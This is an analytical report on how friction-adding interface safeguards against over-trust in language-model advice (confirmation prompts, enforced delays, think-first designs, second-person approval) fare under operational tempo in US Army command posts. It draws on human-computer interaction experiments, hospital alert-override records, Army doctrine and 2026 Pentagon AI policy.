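# Operational tempo and the survival of friction-adding interface designs in command posts

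## Friction, tempo and the ways a safeguard can fail

A command post is the place and staff a commander uses to plan and direct operations, and it can be anything from one vehicle to a large headquarters. In these posts, US Army staffs have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The models write quickly and fluently but are sometimes wrong, and people tend to accept fluent advice. One remedy is to build friction into the software, which means adding a step that takes extra time or effort to prompt the user to think. But a staff that has to decide faster than its enemy always has a reason to remove such steps. The question is whether the steps survive that pressure, and in what form.

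This section uses "friction" in its interface-design sense, not the sense soldiers know from Clausewitz, who meant the accidents that hinder war. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a design element that deliberately raises the time, effort or mental load of accessing a model's output, so that the user considers the task consciously. For a command post, the term must also cover steps between reading the advice and acting on it. A cognitive forcing function is a friction that makes the user reason before accepting advice, for example by requiring the user's own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it began with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

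The US Army defines tempo, in substance, as the speed and rhythm of operations relative to the enemy (quoted in The Five Coat Consulting Group's *Tempo*), so a staff that needs an hour has the tempo if its enemy needs three. C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, assigns speed to the sensor and the shooter, and tempo to the higher levels of command, where it sees no gain in compressing the decision itself. If that is right, half a minute of friction may not reduce tempo at all in a large headquarters, but may reduce it considerably at a desk with a queue of targets.

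### What a staff does with a language model

The most detailed public account comes from three captains on the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade, who wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute about a training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their AI tools pulled tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order and drafted parts of the mission analysis, the staff's first study of what an order requires. A plans officer talked through a defensive operation at the map for twenty minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a formatted draft order made from the transcript. The staff did not let the tools write courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. One reason, the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), is that language models do not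 really understand three-dimensional space.

Other parts of the Army set different limits on the use of models. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the Command and General Staff College has tried using them to wargame courses of action. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental planner that the Army Research Laboratory hopes will cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Targeting staffs use software such as the Maven Smart System, which includes language-model tools. They produce the target package, the file that a commander reviews before a strike.

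Over-trust means accepting machine advice more often than its accuracy warrants. It is also called over-reliance or, for automated systems in general, automation bias. Language models make it likely because their answers come in clean prose and correct format, with a stated reason, whether they are right or wrong. The three captains call this "hidden confidence". Their tools produced wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, invented control measures, and time-distance figures that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 participants that an explanation raised reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, though people relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that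 people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. Newer models err less often than those in that study, but this may not reduce over-trust much, since a reviewer who rarely sees an error has few chances to learn that checking is worthwhile.

### The main designs and what they cost

Most of what follows concerns seven designs. The times come from hospitals, an online nutrition quiz and short writing tasks, so they are reliable for little more than orders of magnitude.

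- A warning banner tells the user that the output may be wrong and requires nothing. It costs a glance. It is also easy to overlook: in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to reminders that interrupted them than to reminders that did not.
- A confirmation prompt asks for one more click. For a comparable hospital pop-up, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, measured 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first exposure and 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.
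- An enforced delay holds the advice back for a fixed time, which was 30 seconds in the experiment that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran on AI advice.
- A design that asks for the user's own answer first hides the advice until the user has committed to a view. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs. With a plain chatbot this took 3.15 minutes on average. With a chatbot that wanted their own draft first it took longer, longer even than writing with no AI.
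- A written justification makes the user type a reason. The nearest timing is for another of Chen and Gero's designs, which refused any request under twenty words and added 3.41 minutes, more than doubling the task.
- Second-person approval needs somebody else's agreement. A pharmacist in *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts* needed about 5 minutes to review flagged opioid orders when nothing had to change, and 21 when the review meant contacting a doctor or nurse. Any wait for the second person to come free is extra.
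- A question from the assistant takes the place of an answer. Chen and Gero's version, which replied only with questions, added 2.96 minutes.

A click takes seconds, a delay perhaps half a minute, and anything that involves writing or another person takes minutes. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which suggests that the most effective designs will be harder to keep in use in a busy headquarters.

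### Five ways of failing

An override occurs when a user dismisses an alert to carry on with the original action. Overrides are the best-recorded way for added friction to fail, but there are others, and each leaves a different trace.

| The friction is | What happens | Trace in the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | The user dismisses it by habit | Override logs: dismissals of nearly everything, within seconds |
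| Shortened | The step keeps its form but gets less time | Review times that fall as the number of items rises |
| Bypassed | The user reaches the same result by another route | Activity in other tools, and less of it in the official one |
| Disabled | Somebody switches the step off | Changed settings |
| Waived | Somebody with authority lifts the requirement | A memo or order with a name and a date |

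Waivers are the easiest to find because an official has to sign them. Bypassing is the hardest to find because the official system doesn't record work that people do elsewhere, so its log can look orderly while the staff uses something else. Designers know about this problem. After early tests, Chen and Gero blocked copy-and-paste in one of their designs so that participants could not move the model's text into their own writing box, where they could read it without the lock or use it word for word.

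Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers a recent example of disabling. It used to ask for permission before many of its actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic later made an automatic mode the default on most plans, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason that users approved 97% of the prompts anyway. Anthropic also claims that the automatic mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Although this evidence is the company's own, it is a useful caution that the five words describe what happened to a friction, not whether anyone was less safe afterwards.

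A friction can also remain on the screen and have stopped working. The pop-up that Wang and colleagues studied reminded doctors to reconsider a patient's catheter. Over twenty months 1,152 doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts, and they dismissed most of those in under three seconds. To describe how the habit builds, the researchers used a simple learning rule:

H(next) = H + α(a − H)

H is the strength of the habit, between 0 and 1, a is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, the highest rate the researchers tried, H rises from 0 to 0.9 after 22 dismissals in a row, which takes 22 minutes at one alert a minute. The researchers assumed the rate and did not measure it, so the figure only illustrates how quickly someone at a busy desk could start dismissing a prompt by habit.

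More demanding steps can also become empty formalities. One of Chen and Gero's participants reached the twenty-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the model's earlier output back in. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode about 92% of 7,098 alerts, mostly with a standard reason, and free-text reasons accounted for just 0.6%. Requiring a second signature does not solve the problem by itself. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* observed second checks at a hospital that required two nurses to sign for children's medicines, and judged them "performative at best". The nurses were short of staff and time, and some thought the check superfluous for many familiar drugs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*,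 reviewed 14 studies and also list time pressure and the absence of a free colleague among the causes.

But a high approval rate does not prove that a safeguard has failed. If a machine is right 97 times in 100, a careful reviewer approves 97% of its output. The relevant measure is how often reviewers approve wrong items, which an approval log can't show unless someone later works out which items were wrong. Experimenters can measure this because they plant the errors themselves, but a headquarters at war usually can't.

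### Sixty items an hour

In a hypothetical headquarters, an officer spends 60 seconds reviewing each machine-generated item and clears 60 an hour. The software then gains a compulsory 30-second step for each item. If the officer still reviews each item for a full minute, each one takes 90 seconds and output falls to 40 an hour. If the headquarters still expects 60 an hour, the new step leaves only 30 seconds to review each item.

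In general, with n items an hour and f seconds of friction per item, the time left to review each one is 3,600/n − f seconds. If a quota fixes n, every second of friction comes out of the review, so friction can displace the attention it was meant to create. At 90 items an hour, the officer in the example has 10 seconds to review each item. At 120, the officer has no time for review and can only sit through the step and approve.

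The rates are plausible. Bell told Breaking Defense that his brigade's intelligence section received over 25,000 spot reports in ten days, about one every 35 seconds, and processed all of them with AI. Several people share such a load, and nothing suggests that a human checked each report, but adding a 30-second step to every one would have taken up nearly all of one person's time around the clock.

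The arithmetic assumes that friction and review are separate activities, but the designers of an enforced delay hope the user will study the problem while waiting. Some evidence suggests that time spent early can be recovered later. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write an essay and then judge AI-written passages on the same sources. One group had to state a position and a supporting argument before the chatbot would draft text for them. They spent more time writing than people with an ordinary chatbot and less time judging the passages, with no significant difference in total time and no evident loss of accuracy. But participants had no quota, and writing the essay prepared them for the judging. Work on one of sixty unrelated targets does not prepare the user for the next. Time pressure may also affect the result, since *Investigating the Effects of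 LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with sufficient time did best with late access to a model.

A headquarters can limit the delay by putting a second officer on the queue or by keeping the step only for the items that matter most. If one item in ten gets the 30 seconds, the average rises to 63 seconds and output falls only to 57 an hour. Language models also free time that could be used for friction. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a staff-college test in which two students with AI agents finished a mission analysis in 2 hours, while 14 students working by hand took about 5, although the AI version lacked maps and graphics. The three hours saved would cover 360 half-minute steps, but a commander could instead use them to issue the order earlier.

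### How direct the evidence is

No public study follows a friction-adding design for a language model through combat. The Fort Polk account describes a real staff using real language models, but on an exercise, in conditions the captains call benign, connected and unclassified. Errors there were caught because the section chiefs refused to treat a draft as already checked. That safeguard was a habit rather than a step in the software, and the captains urge units to write their limits on AI into standing procedures before operational pressure tests those limits.

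The evidence is therefore partly analogy. Human review of machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran is the closest match, since it concerns machine advice in war, but outsiders depend heavily on press reports and official statements, and a system that generates targets need not be a language model. Patriot air defence in 2003 provides evidence from combat, but about an older kind of automation. The Army's experience with its command-post software shows what staffs do when they dislike the official tool, but that software gave no machine advice for them to over-trust. US doctrine and policy apply directly to command posts, but they describe what the institution wants, and staff working through the night may not follow them.

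Timed experiments test friction on machine advice directly, but mostly with civilians and low stakes. The programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studies friction in dialogue with language models. It is the closest match in design, though it is research and not a fielded safeguard. Two cases are only analogies. Automatic ground-collision avoidance takes over a fighter's controls when a crash is imminent, whereas a friction-adding design would only prompt the user, but it is relevant to how military users treat a safeguard that gets in their way. Hospital alerts are unrelated to war, but hospitals can log every dismissal to the second, and no armed force has published anything comparable.

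## Experiments on friction with and without time pressure

Researchers have mostly tested friction on people who were not under time pressure. Much of the later work builds on a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. The researchers defined over-trust as following a wrong suggestion on a meal that the participant would have handled better alone.

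Designers had hoped that explanations would solve the problem, since a user who sees the machine's reasons can in principle spot the bad ones. Buçinca and colleagues argued that people rarely do this work. They form a general impression of how competent the machine is, and an explanation can improve that impression just by being there. The researchers therefore tried three designs that interrupt people at the moment of decision:

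- On demand: the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked to see it.
- Update: the participant chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Two comparison groups got the suggestion and its explanation at once, and one of them also saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. A sixth group had no AI. Taken together, the three forcing designs significantly reduced over-trust compared with the explanations, but did not eliminate it. Users rated the most effective designs poorly, which the researchers had also predicted.

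The benefit went mainly to people who score high on Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how willing someone is to make a mental effort. They are presumably the most likely to check advice anyway, so a headquarters shouldn't expect the officers who check least to benefit most from such a design.

Later work mostly supported the idea of thinking first. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, by Zhi, Kumar and Lee, cites two experiments in which people had enough time. Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations helped mathematics students most if they had attempted the problems first. Qin and colleagues (2025) found that writers had more original ideas if they got the model only in the second half of the task.

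A separate line of research examined time pressure. Gonthier (2023) found that hurried people reason worse and rely more on rules of thumb. Cao and colleagues (2023) studied how time pressure affects agreement with AI recommendations, and Swaroop and colleagues (2024) varied time pressure and whether people saw the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision. Both studies used tasks with a fixed set of answers, unlike the work of a staff that reads many documents and recommends a course of action. Swaroop's group later described a class of "over-reliers". Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) summarize them as people who put in less effort and feel less agency when an AI supports their decisions.

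### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi and colleagues studied access timing and time pressure together in an open-ended task. They asked 393 people to play members of a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the local water and was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and write an essay justifying their decision. They had seven documents, including a map of the contamination, a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant birthday interview with the company's founder.

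Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. The shorter limit was about half the 20 minutes that people in a pilot test took on average without a limit. Participants had access to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness, and lost a point for each fabrication, repetition or writing error.

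| Access to the model | Score, 10 minutes | Score, 30 minutes | Gain from the extra 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, the people who had the model from the start did best, and those who got it late did worst. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, and the people who worked alone first did best. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 2.9 points within each group. People with early access scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than those with late access when time was short, and about 0.4 standard deviations lower when time was sufficient.

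The evidence is stronger for the first half of this reversal than for the second. At 10 minutes, the advantage of early or continuous access over late access is statistically significant, although neither group scored significantly higher than people with no model. At 30 minutes, none of the gaps between essay scores is significant by itself, so the claim that early access hurts when there is plenty of time rests on a trend. The interaction between access timing and available time is significant (p < 0.001) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores that the other factors leave unexplained. The firmest result is in the last column of the table, where extra time raised scores by three or four points for people who started alone and by about one point or less for people who started with the model.

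The interaction logs and the participants' own accounts suggest why. Under the short deadline, the early group used the model mostly to summarise the documents. The late group got it after six minutes and forty seconds, and 38% of them made little or no use of it. On average, the late group added 0.68 arguments in the remaining time. With 30 minutes, people who had the model from the start seem to have settled on their first ideas. They produced almost no more arguments of their own than the 10-minute groups did, while people who started alone produced about two more. People with continuous access could later summarise only about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people who never had the model. Yet participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so a staff officer in the same position would probably not notice these effects.

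A straight line between the two time limits would put the crossover at about 22 minutes, close to the 20 minutes people took without a limit. Two points can't show that the relationship is linear, but the line suggests a plausible rule of thumb that it makes sense to ask people to think first when they have roughly as much time as they would take unhurried, but not when they have half that.

This finding counts against "think first, then see the advice" in a command post under pressure. The model was most useful to hurried people for getting them through the reading, and a design that locks them out of the model at first removes that help when they need it most. On this evidence, a commander who switched off such a lock before a short deadline would be making a reasonable choice.

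However, the evidence has a large gap because the experiment did not measure how well friction protects people from bad help, which is the reason for having it. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests and pilots in which the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the experiment measured only what people lose when friction delays good help. The scoring also rewards the number of arguments and does not assess whether the city should have taken the money, whereas a commander cares mostly about the decision. Finally, late access only delayed use of the model. Participants did not have to commit to an answer before seeing its advice, as those in the 2021 "update" design did, so the experiment did not directly test that kind of friction.

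The participants were also civilians recruited online, and the problem was new to them. Experienced officers might need less help with the reading and gain more from a few minutes alone. The deadline was a timer on a screen, and there was no enemy who could exploit a delay or plant a false report among the documents.

### Questioning a machine's plan

Staffs also use AI to draft plans, and the closest civilian equivalent is an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. In the summer of 2025 they had 214 people review AI output for five writing jobs, such as summarising a news article or tidying up council minutes. Each job came with a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. The researchers put a wrong step in one of the five plans, left a step out of another, and added irrelevant steps to a third. Participants then wrote feedback, and those who accepted faulty work showed over-trust.

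Before the final judgement, one group only had to press "Proceed". A second group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. A third had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group did both exercises.

The people who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the people who asked "what if" accepted it most often. The difference is statistically significant but modest (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). These tests therefore give a reason to prefer the assumptions prompt to the "what if" prompt, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just pressed "Proceed".

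A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and between tasks, conflicts with the raw figures. It gives the assumptions group less than half the odds of accurate feedback that the "Proceed" group had (an odds ratio of 0.45, p = 0.002). It also shows people doing better on the jobs with planted faults, although the raw figures show that they did worse. Both reversals would follow if the statistical model had been predicting inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, but that is only a guess. If it is right, looking for assumptions helped considerably, but if the odds ratio is correct as printed, the prompt did harm.

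Users' opinions were a poor guide to what reduced over-trust. They rated the double exercise significantly more helpful than either prompt alone, although it did not significantly reduce over-trust and they found it more demanding than the assumptions prompt. Ghosh and colleagues also write that users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but that difference was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four the what-if prompt. Forcing functions are roughly meant to interrupt users' thinking, but one interviewee complained that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process".

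Participants in this study most liked a design that may not work at all, while those in the 2021 study disliked the designs that worked best. An army that chose its safeguards by surveying users could easily pick the wrong one, though the survey would still help predict which designs a staff will tolerate. The participants in this study had no tight deadline, and the researchers list time pressure among the real-world conditions that could change how much effort people put into reviewing a plan.

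### Friction inside the conversation

Two studies from the second half of 2026 added friction to the chat itself. Chen and Gero compared six designs. Three were described earlier: a minimum prompt length, a requirement that users write their own draft first, and an assistant that replies only with questions. The other three limited each answer to one sentence, revealed it for 15 seconds at a time, or blurred it unless the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard. All six raised people's reported workload, and with each one the task took longer on average than writing without AI.

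That last figure is a serious problem under high tempo. If friction takes more time than the model saves, the easiest option for a hurried user is to stop using the model. One participant said of the timed display, "I just wrote it myself." A designer worried about over-trust might count this as a success, because people can't over-trust a tool they no longer use, but a headquarters that bought the tool to save time would see it as a failure. It would probably remove the friction before changing anything else.

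The study also gives mixed support for asking users for their own draft first. This design raised frustration the least, by 2.29 points compared with more than 7.5 for the minimum prompt length and the timed display. But it was the only one of the six designs that did not significantly improve people's memory of what they had written. Chen and Gero suggest that after people contributed their draft, the model still gave them fairly complete prose, which they could adopt without much thought. People remembered their writing best with the assistant that only asked questions, which required them to produce the answer themselves. However, one user who already knew what to argue and needed supporting facts found the questions frustrating.

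These results come from 24 people writing paragraphs of 50 to 80 words. The study had no planted errors, so it measured memory and a sense of ownership instead of over-trust. Several participants wanted friction they could switch on and off to suit the task. That is sensible for a student or an essayist, but command post staff would probably switch it off whenever they were busiest.

Su and colleagues tried to make the friction respond to the user. Their assistant began in a guided mode, which coached people through an essay on the four-day week. It switched to a writing mode, in which it would write text for them, only after their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A second group got the same two modes, but their writing mode unlocked on a schedule copied from someone in the first group, regardless of what they had written. This control separates the effect of having thought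 about the task from the effect of waiting.

A delay alone did not reliably get people to think. Of the 60 people whose writing mode unlocked on the copied schedule, only 22 had written a position and an argument by then, and 16 had written nothing. A fixed delay in a command post would have the same weakness, since an officer can spend it on something else.

Unlocking by engagement had a limited measurable advantage. Text copied word for word from the assistant made up 27% of the final essays in the first group and 25% in the second, which was not a significant difference, compared with 47% for people with an ordinary chatbot. So the restriction on text generation seems to have reduced copying whether or not it responded to the user. In the later test, where people judged AI-written passages without help, the engagement group worked faster than the scheduled group and was better at naming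 the type of error, but it was no better at spotting errors. The researchers recruited the scheduled group separately, after the others had finished, and a software fault kept the writing mode from unlocking for 14 of its 94 members. Small differences between the two groups therefore deserve some caution.

Nine of the 107 people in the engagement group never met the condition for unlocking the writing mode. In a headquarters, locking one user in twelve out of a function would soon lead to requests for a waiver. But fewer than half of the 98 who unlocked the mode then used it, and most seem to have been content with the guided mode. A lock that leaves people with something useful in the meantime may provoke less resistance than one that leaves them with only a blurred screen.

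### What a caught error costs

The passage test gives a rough measure of how well people check AI text without time pressure. With the sources available and no time limit, participants across all four groups recognised 779 of 1,592 flawed passages (49%). Friction could therefore help, but its drawbacks depend on how often the AI is wrong.

Suppose a 30-second step raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 50% to 70%. If one item in 20 is wrong, the step catches one extra error in every 100 items, at a cost of 50 minutes. If only one item in 100 is wrong, the same step catches one extra error in every 500 items, and the cost rises to more than four hours. In general:

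time per extra error caught = f / (p × c)

Here f is the friction per item, p is the share of items that are wrong, and c is the increase in the share of errors that reviewers catch. The 20-point increase is invented, and no experiment described here measured c under a deadline. But under this formula, better models make friction harder to defend, even where a single missed error could kill people, because errors become rarer while the friction per item stays the same. DARPA's programme explores one response, which is to interrupt people only when the model is uncertain. This would raise p for the items that get the extra step.

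Laboratory figures for c are probably too favourable, because the experimenters made the friction hard to avoid. Zhi and colleagues told people not to use other tools, and their software raised an alert if anyone left the page. Su and colleagues blocked copying between the study and other windows, partly to keep people from using outside chatbots. These precautions are sensible in an experiment, but they mean that the results describe friction that people could not easily bypass, disable or have waived. Evidence of what people do when they have those options has to come from the field, such as hospital records of overridden alerts.

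Speed trials with military staff are also hard to interpret because the results depend on which steps are timed. This applies to any test of people working with AI, including the US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025 and 2026. For example, a staff might take 60 minutes to write a plan by hand, while a model drafts it in one minute and an officer checks the draft in 20. The model is 60 times faster if only drafting is timed, but not quite three times faster if checking is included. A five-minute forcing step would look prohibitive if checking were left out, because it would raise the time from one minute to six. With checking included, the time would rise from 21 minutes to 26, which is still less than half the time the staff needed by hand.

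## Doctrine that rewards speed and the 2026 power to waive requirements

Whether a headquarters treats checking as part of the job or as lost time depends partly on what its superiors ask for. US Army doctrine emphasizes tempo, and ADP 6-0, the Army's manual on mission command, teaches that a commander who decides and acts faster than the enemy can keep the enemy reacting. Mission command also saves time because commanders explain an operation's purpose and let subordinates work out how to achieve it, so fewer decisions have to go up the chain.

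### Time limits and checks in the Army's manuals

FM 5-0, the planning manual, applies this preference through its one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates. A brigade that gets an order 24 hours ahead therefore has up to 8 hours to plan. Its battalions can use a third of the remaining 16 hours, or 5 hours 20 minutes, which leaves 10 hours 40 minutes for companies and platoons. Sixty compulsory 30-second steps would take half an hour, or about 6% of the brigade's share. That is manageable if the brigade still finishes on time, but any overrun reduces the time its subordinate units have to prepare.

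The manual also allows a commander who is short of time to abbreviate the planning process, for example by telling the staff to develop only one course of action. The steps stay the same, but the staff spends less time on them. For decisions in the middle of an operation, Army doctrine has a separate rapid decision-making and synchronization process. The staff compares the situation with the order, determines what kind of decision the situation requires, develops a response, refines and validates it, and carries it out. The aim is a timely and workable answer, even if a better one exists. Experienced staffs can do much of this in their heads, so a forcing step of several minutes could take longer than the decision.

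The same manuals require many checks. Planners must keep testing their assumptions and replace them with facts where they can. Before an order goes out, the staff compares the main text with its annexes to find gaps and contradictions. Subordinate commanders then explain the plan back to their superior, and units rehearse it. These checks could catch many of the errors that the captains at Fort Polk found in their AI drafts.

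But people do all of these tasks, and none depends on a software feature. A staff could remove every confirmation prompt from its AI tools and still do everything the manuals ask. It could also spend five minutes instead of an hour comparing the order with its annexes and still record the check as done. Doctrine therefore gives some protection against skipping a check, but much less against shortening it.

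### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the preference for speed to AI in a strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has also been called since September 2025. The memorandum sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The memorandum is therefore directly relevant to command posts, although Hegseth does not mention interface friction.

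Under the heading "Speed Wins", he orders the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to set "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics" for all seven projects and report on them every month. He does not define operational cycle time. It could mean the time between software updates, which a confirmation prompt does not affect. If it includes the time a staff takes to reach a decision, any delay that friction adds makes the monthly figure worse, and the figure leaves out the errors that friction prevents.

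In another clause, which may matter more, Hegseth wants future funding to depend principally on measures of how much people use each AI system and how it affects the mission. A measure of mission effect could reward a tool that prevents mistakes, but usage is much easier to count. A programme manager whose budget depends on usage has a reason to remove even friction that works, since users may give up on a slow tool, as one of Chen and Gero's participants did.

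Hegseth also wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper, that the authorizations a system needs before it can run on military networks routinely take three to six months or longer. The 30-day target also leaves little time to test safeguards. The value of a checking step depends on how often the model is wrong, which can change with each new model. A three-month trial that began on the day of a model's release would end two months after the model was due in service. But newer models often make fewer mistakes, so a headquarters that waits six months for an update may be using a less reliable tool in the meantime.

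The most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, so Hegseth may be accepting some risk of misbehaving models. In a large bureaucracy, it can also mean getting different offices to agree, in which case he is accepting less coordination. He does not say which he means, and the line makes sense either way. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on defence legislation, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) take the line as a sign of how the department will probably weigh security against speed.

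The memorandum then calls for a "wartime approach" to "blockers", which include testing, certification and the authorizations that Courtney describes. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive "non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles to higher officials. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez reports a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

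Finally, Hegseth requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", with contract language that permits "any lawful use". A pause before an answer slows a lawful use but doesn't prevent it, so on a strict reading this clause doesn't prohibit one. A vendor might still hesitate to build one in. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, requires contracts that bar vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal. A vendor that added a compulsory delay to software already in use could be accused of degrading the system.

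### What the board can waive

The memorandum does not define "non-statutory requirements". The term ordinarily covers any requirement that does not come from an act of Congress, including the department's own directives, instructions and manuals, the regulations of the armed services, and the specifications of individual programmes. The board cannot waive a statute and, because it sits inside the department, presumably cannot set aside a presidential order either.

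A requirement for an interface safeguard would almost certainly count as non-statutory, because Congress has not legislated for confirmation prompts or compulsory delays. It would come from a contract, a specification or a unit's standing procedures. However, the board exists to remove obstacles to experimentation and fielding, and a prompt in software that soldiers already have obstructs neither. A programme office or local administrator could probably switch the prompt off without asking the board.

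The board is more likely to affect friction indirectly, through testing. Courtney cites a department manual on testing AI-enabled systems, whose requirement that the government use test data independent of the contractor's training data is also non-statutory. If the board waived that requirement for a planning tool, the department might have no independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong, which would make it harder to judge how much checking the tool needs.

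No public account identifies a requirement that the board has waived. The board doesn't have to publish its decisions, so it may have waived many requirements or none. Courtney argues that it does too little. He calls it a "reactive mechanism" that deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise, and recommends a standing certification system with different levels of assurance. At present, he writes, one service's test authority doesn't have to look at another's results for a similar system.

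A later memorandum on defences against drones, which did not come from the board, shows more clearly how the approach works in practice. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. In effect, the memorandum shifts friction from approval to refusal. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth has since reissued it, so some details may have changed.

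The department has also added at least one check. Its chief information officer issued rules for AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and that a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that matter for safety or security. This is effectively second-person approval, so the drive for speed has not ruled out friction everywhere. But the requirement applies to software developers, who usually have more time than an officer with a queue of targets, and it is also non-statutory.

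### Rules that remain

Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not necessarily mean that a person controls each shot. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that a person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The 2023 edition also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with the system's status shown and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but it does not require interfaces to slow anyone down.

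The directive also applies to weapons, so it doesn't cover a language model that drafts orders, and it probably doesn't cover one that ranks targets for an officer to approve. The directive has its own waiver as well. Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

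The directive may soon change. In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the waiver board, had told senators in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short timetable. In a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then withdraw access to bases. He also asked how the new version would deal with targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems.

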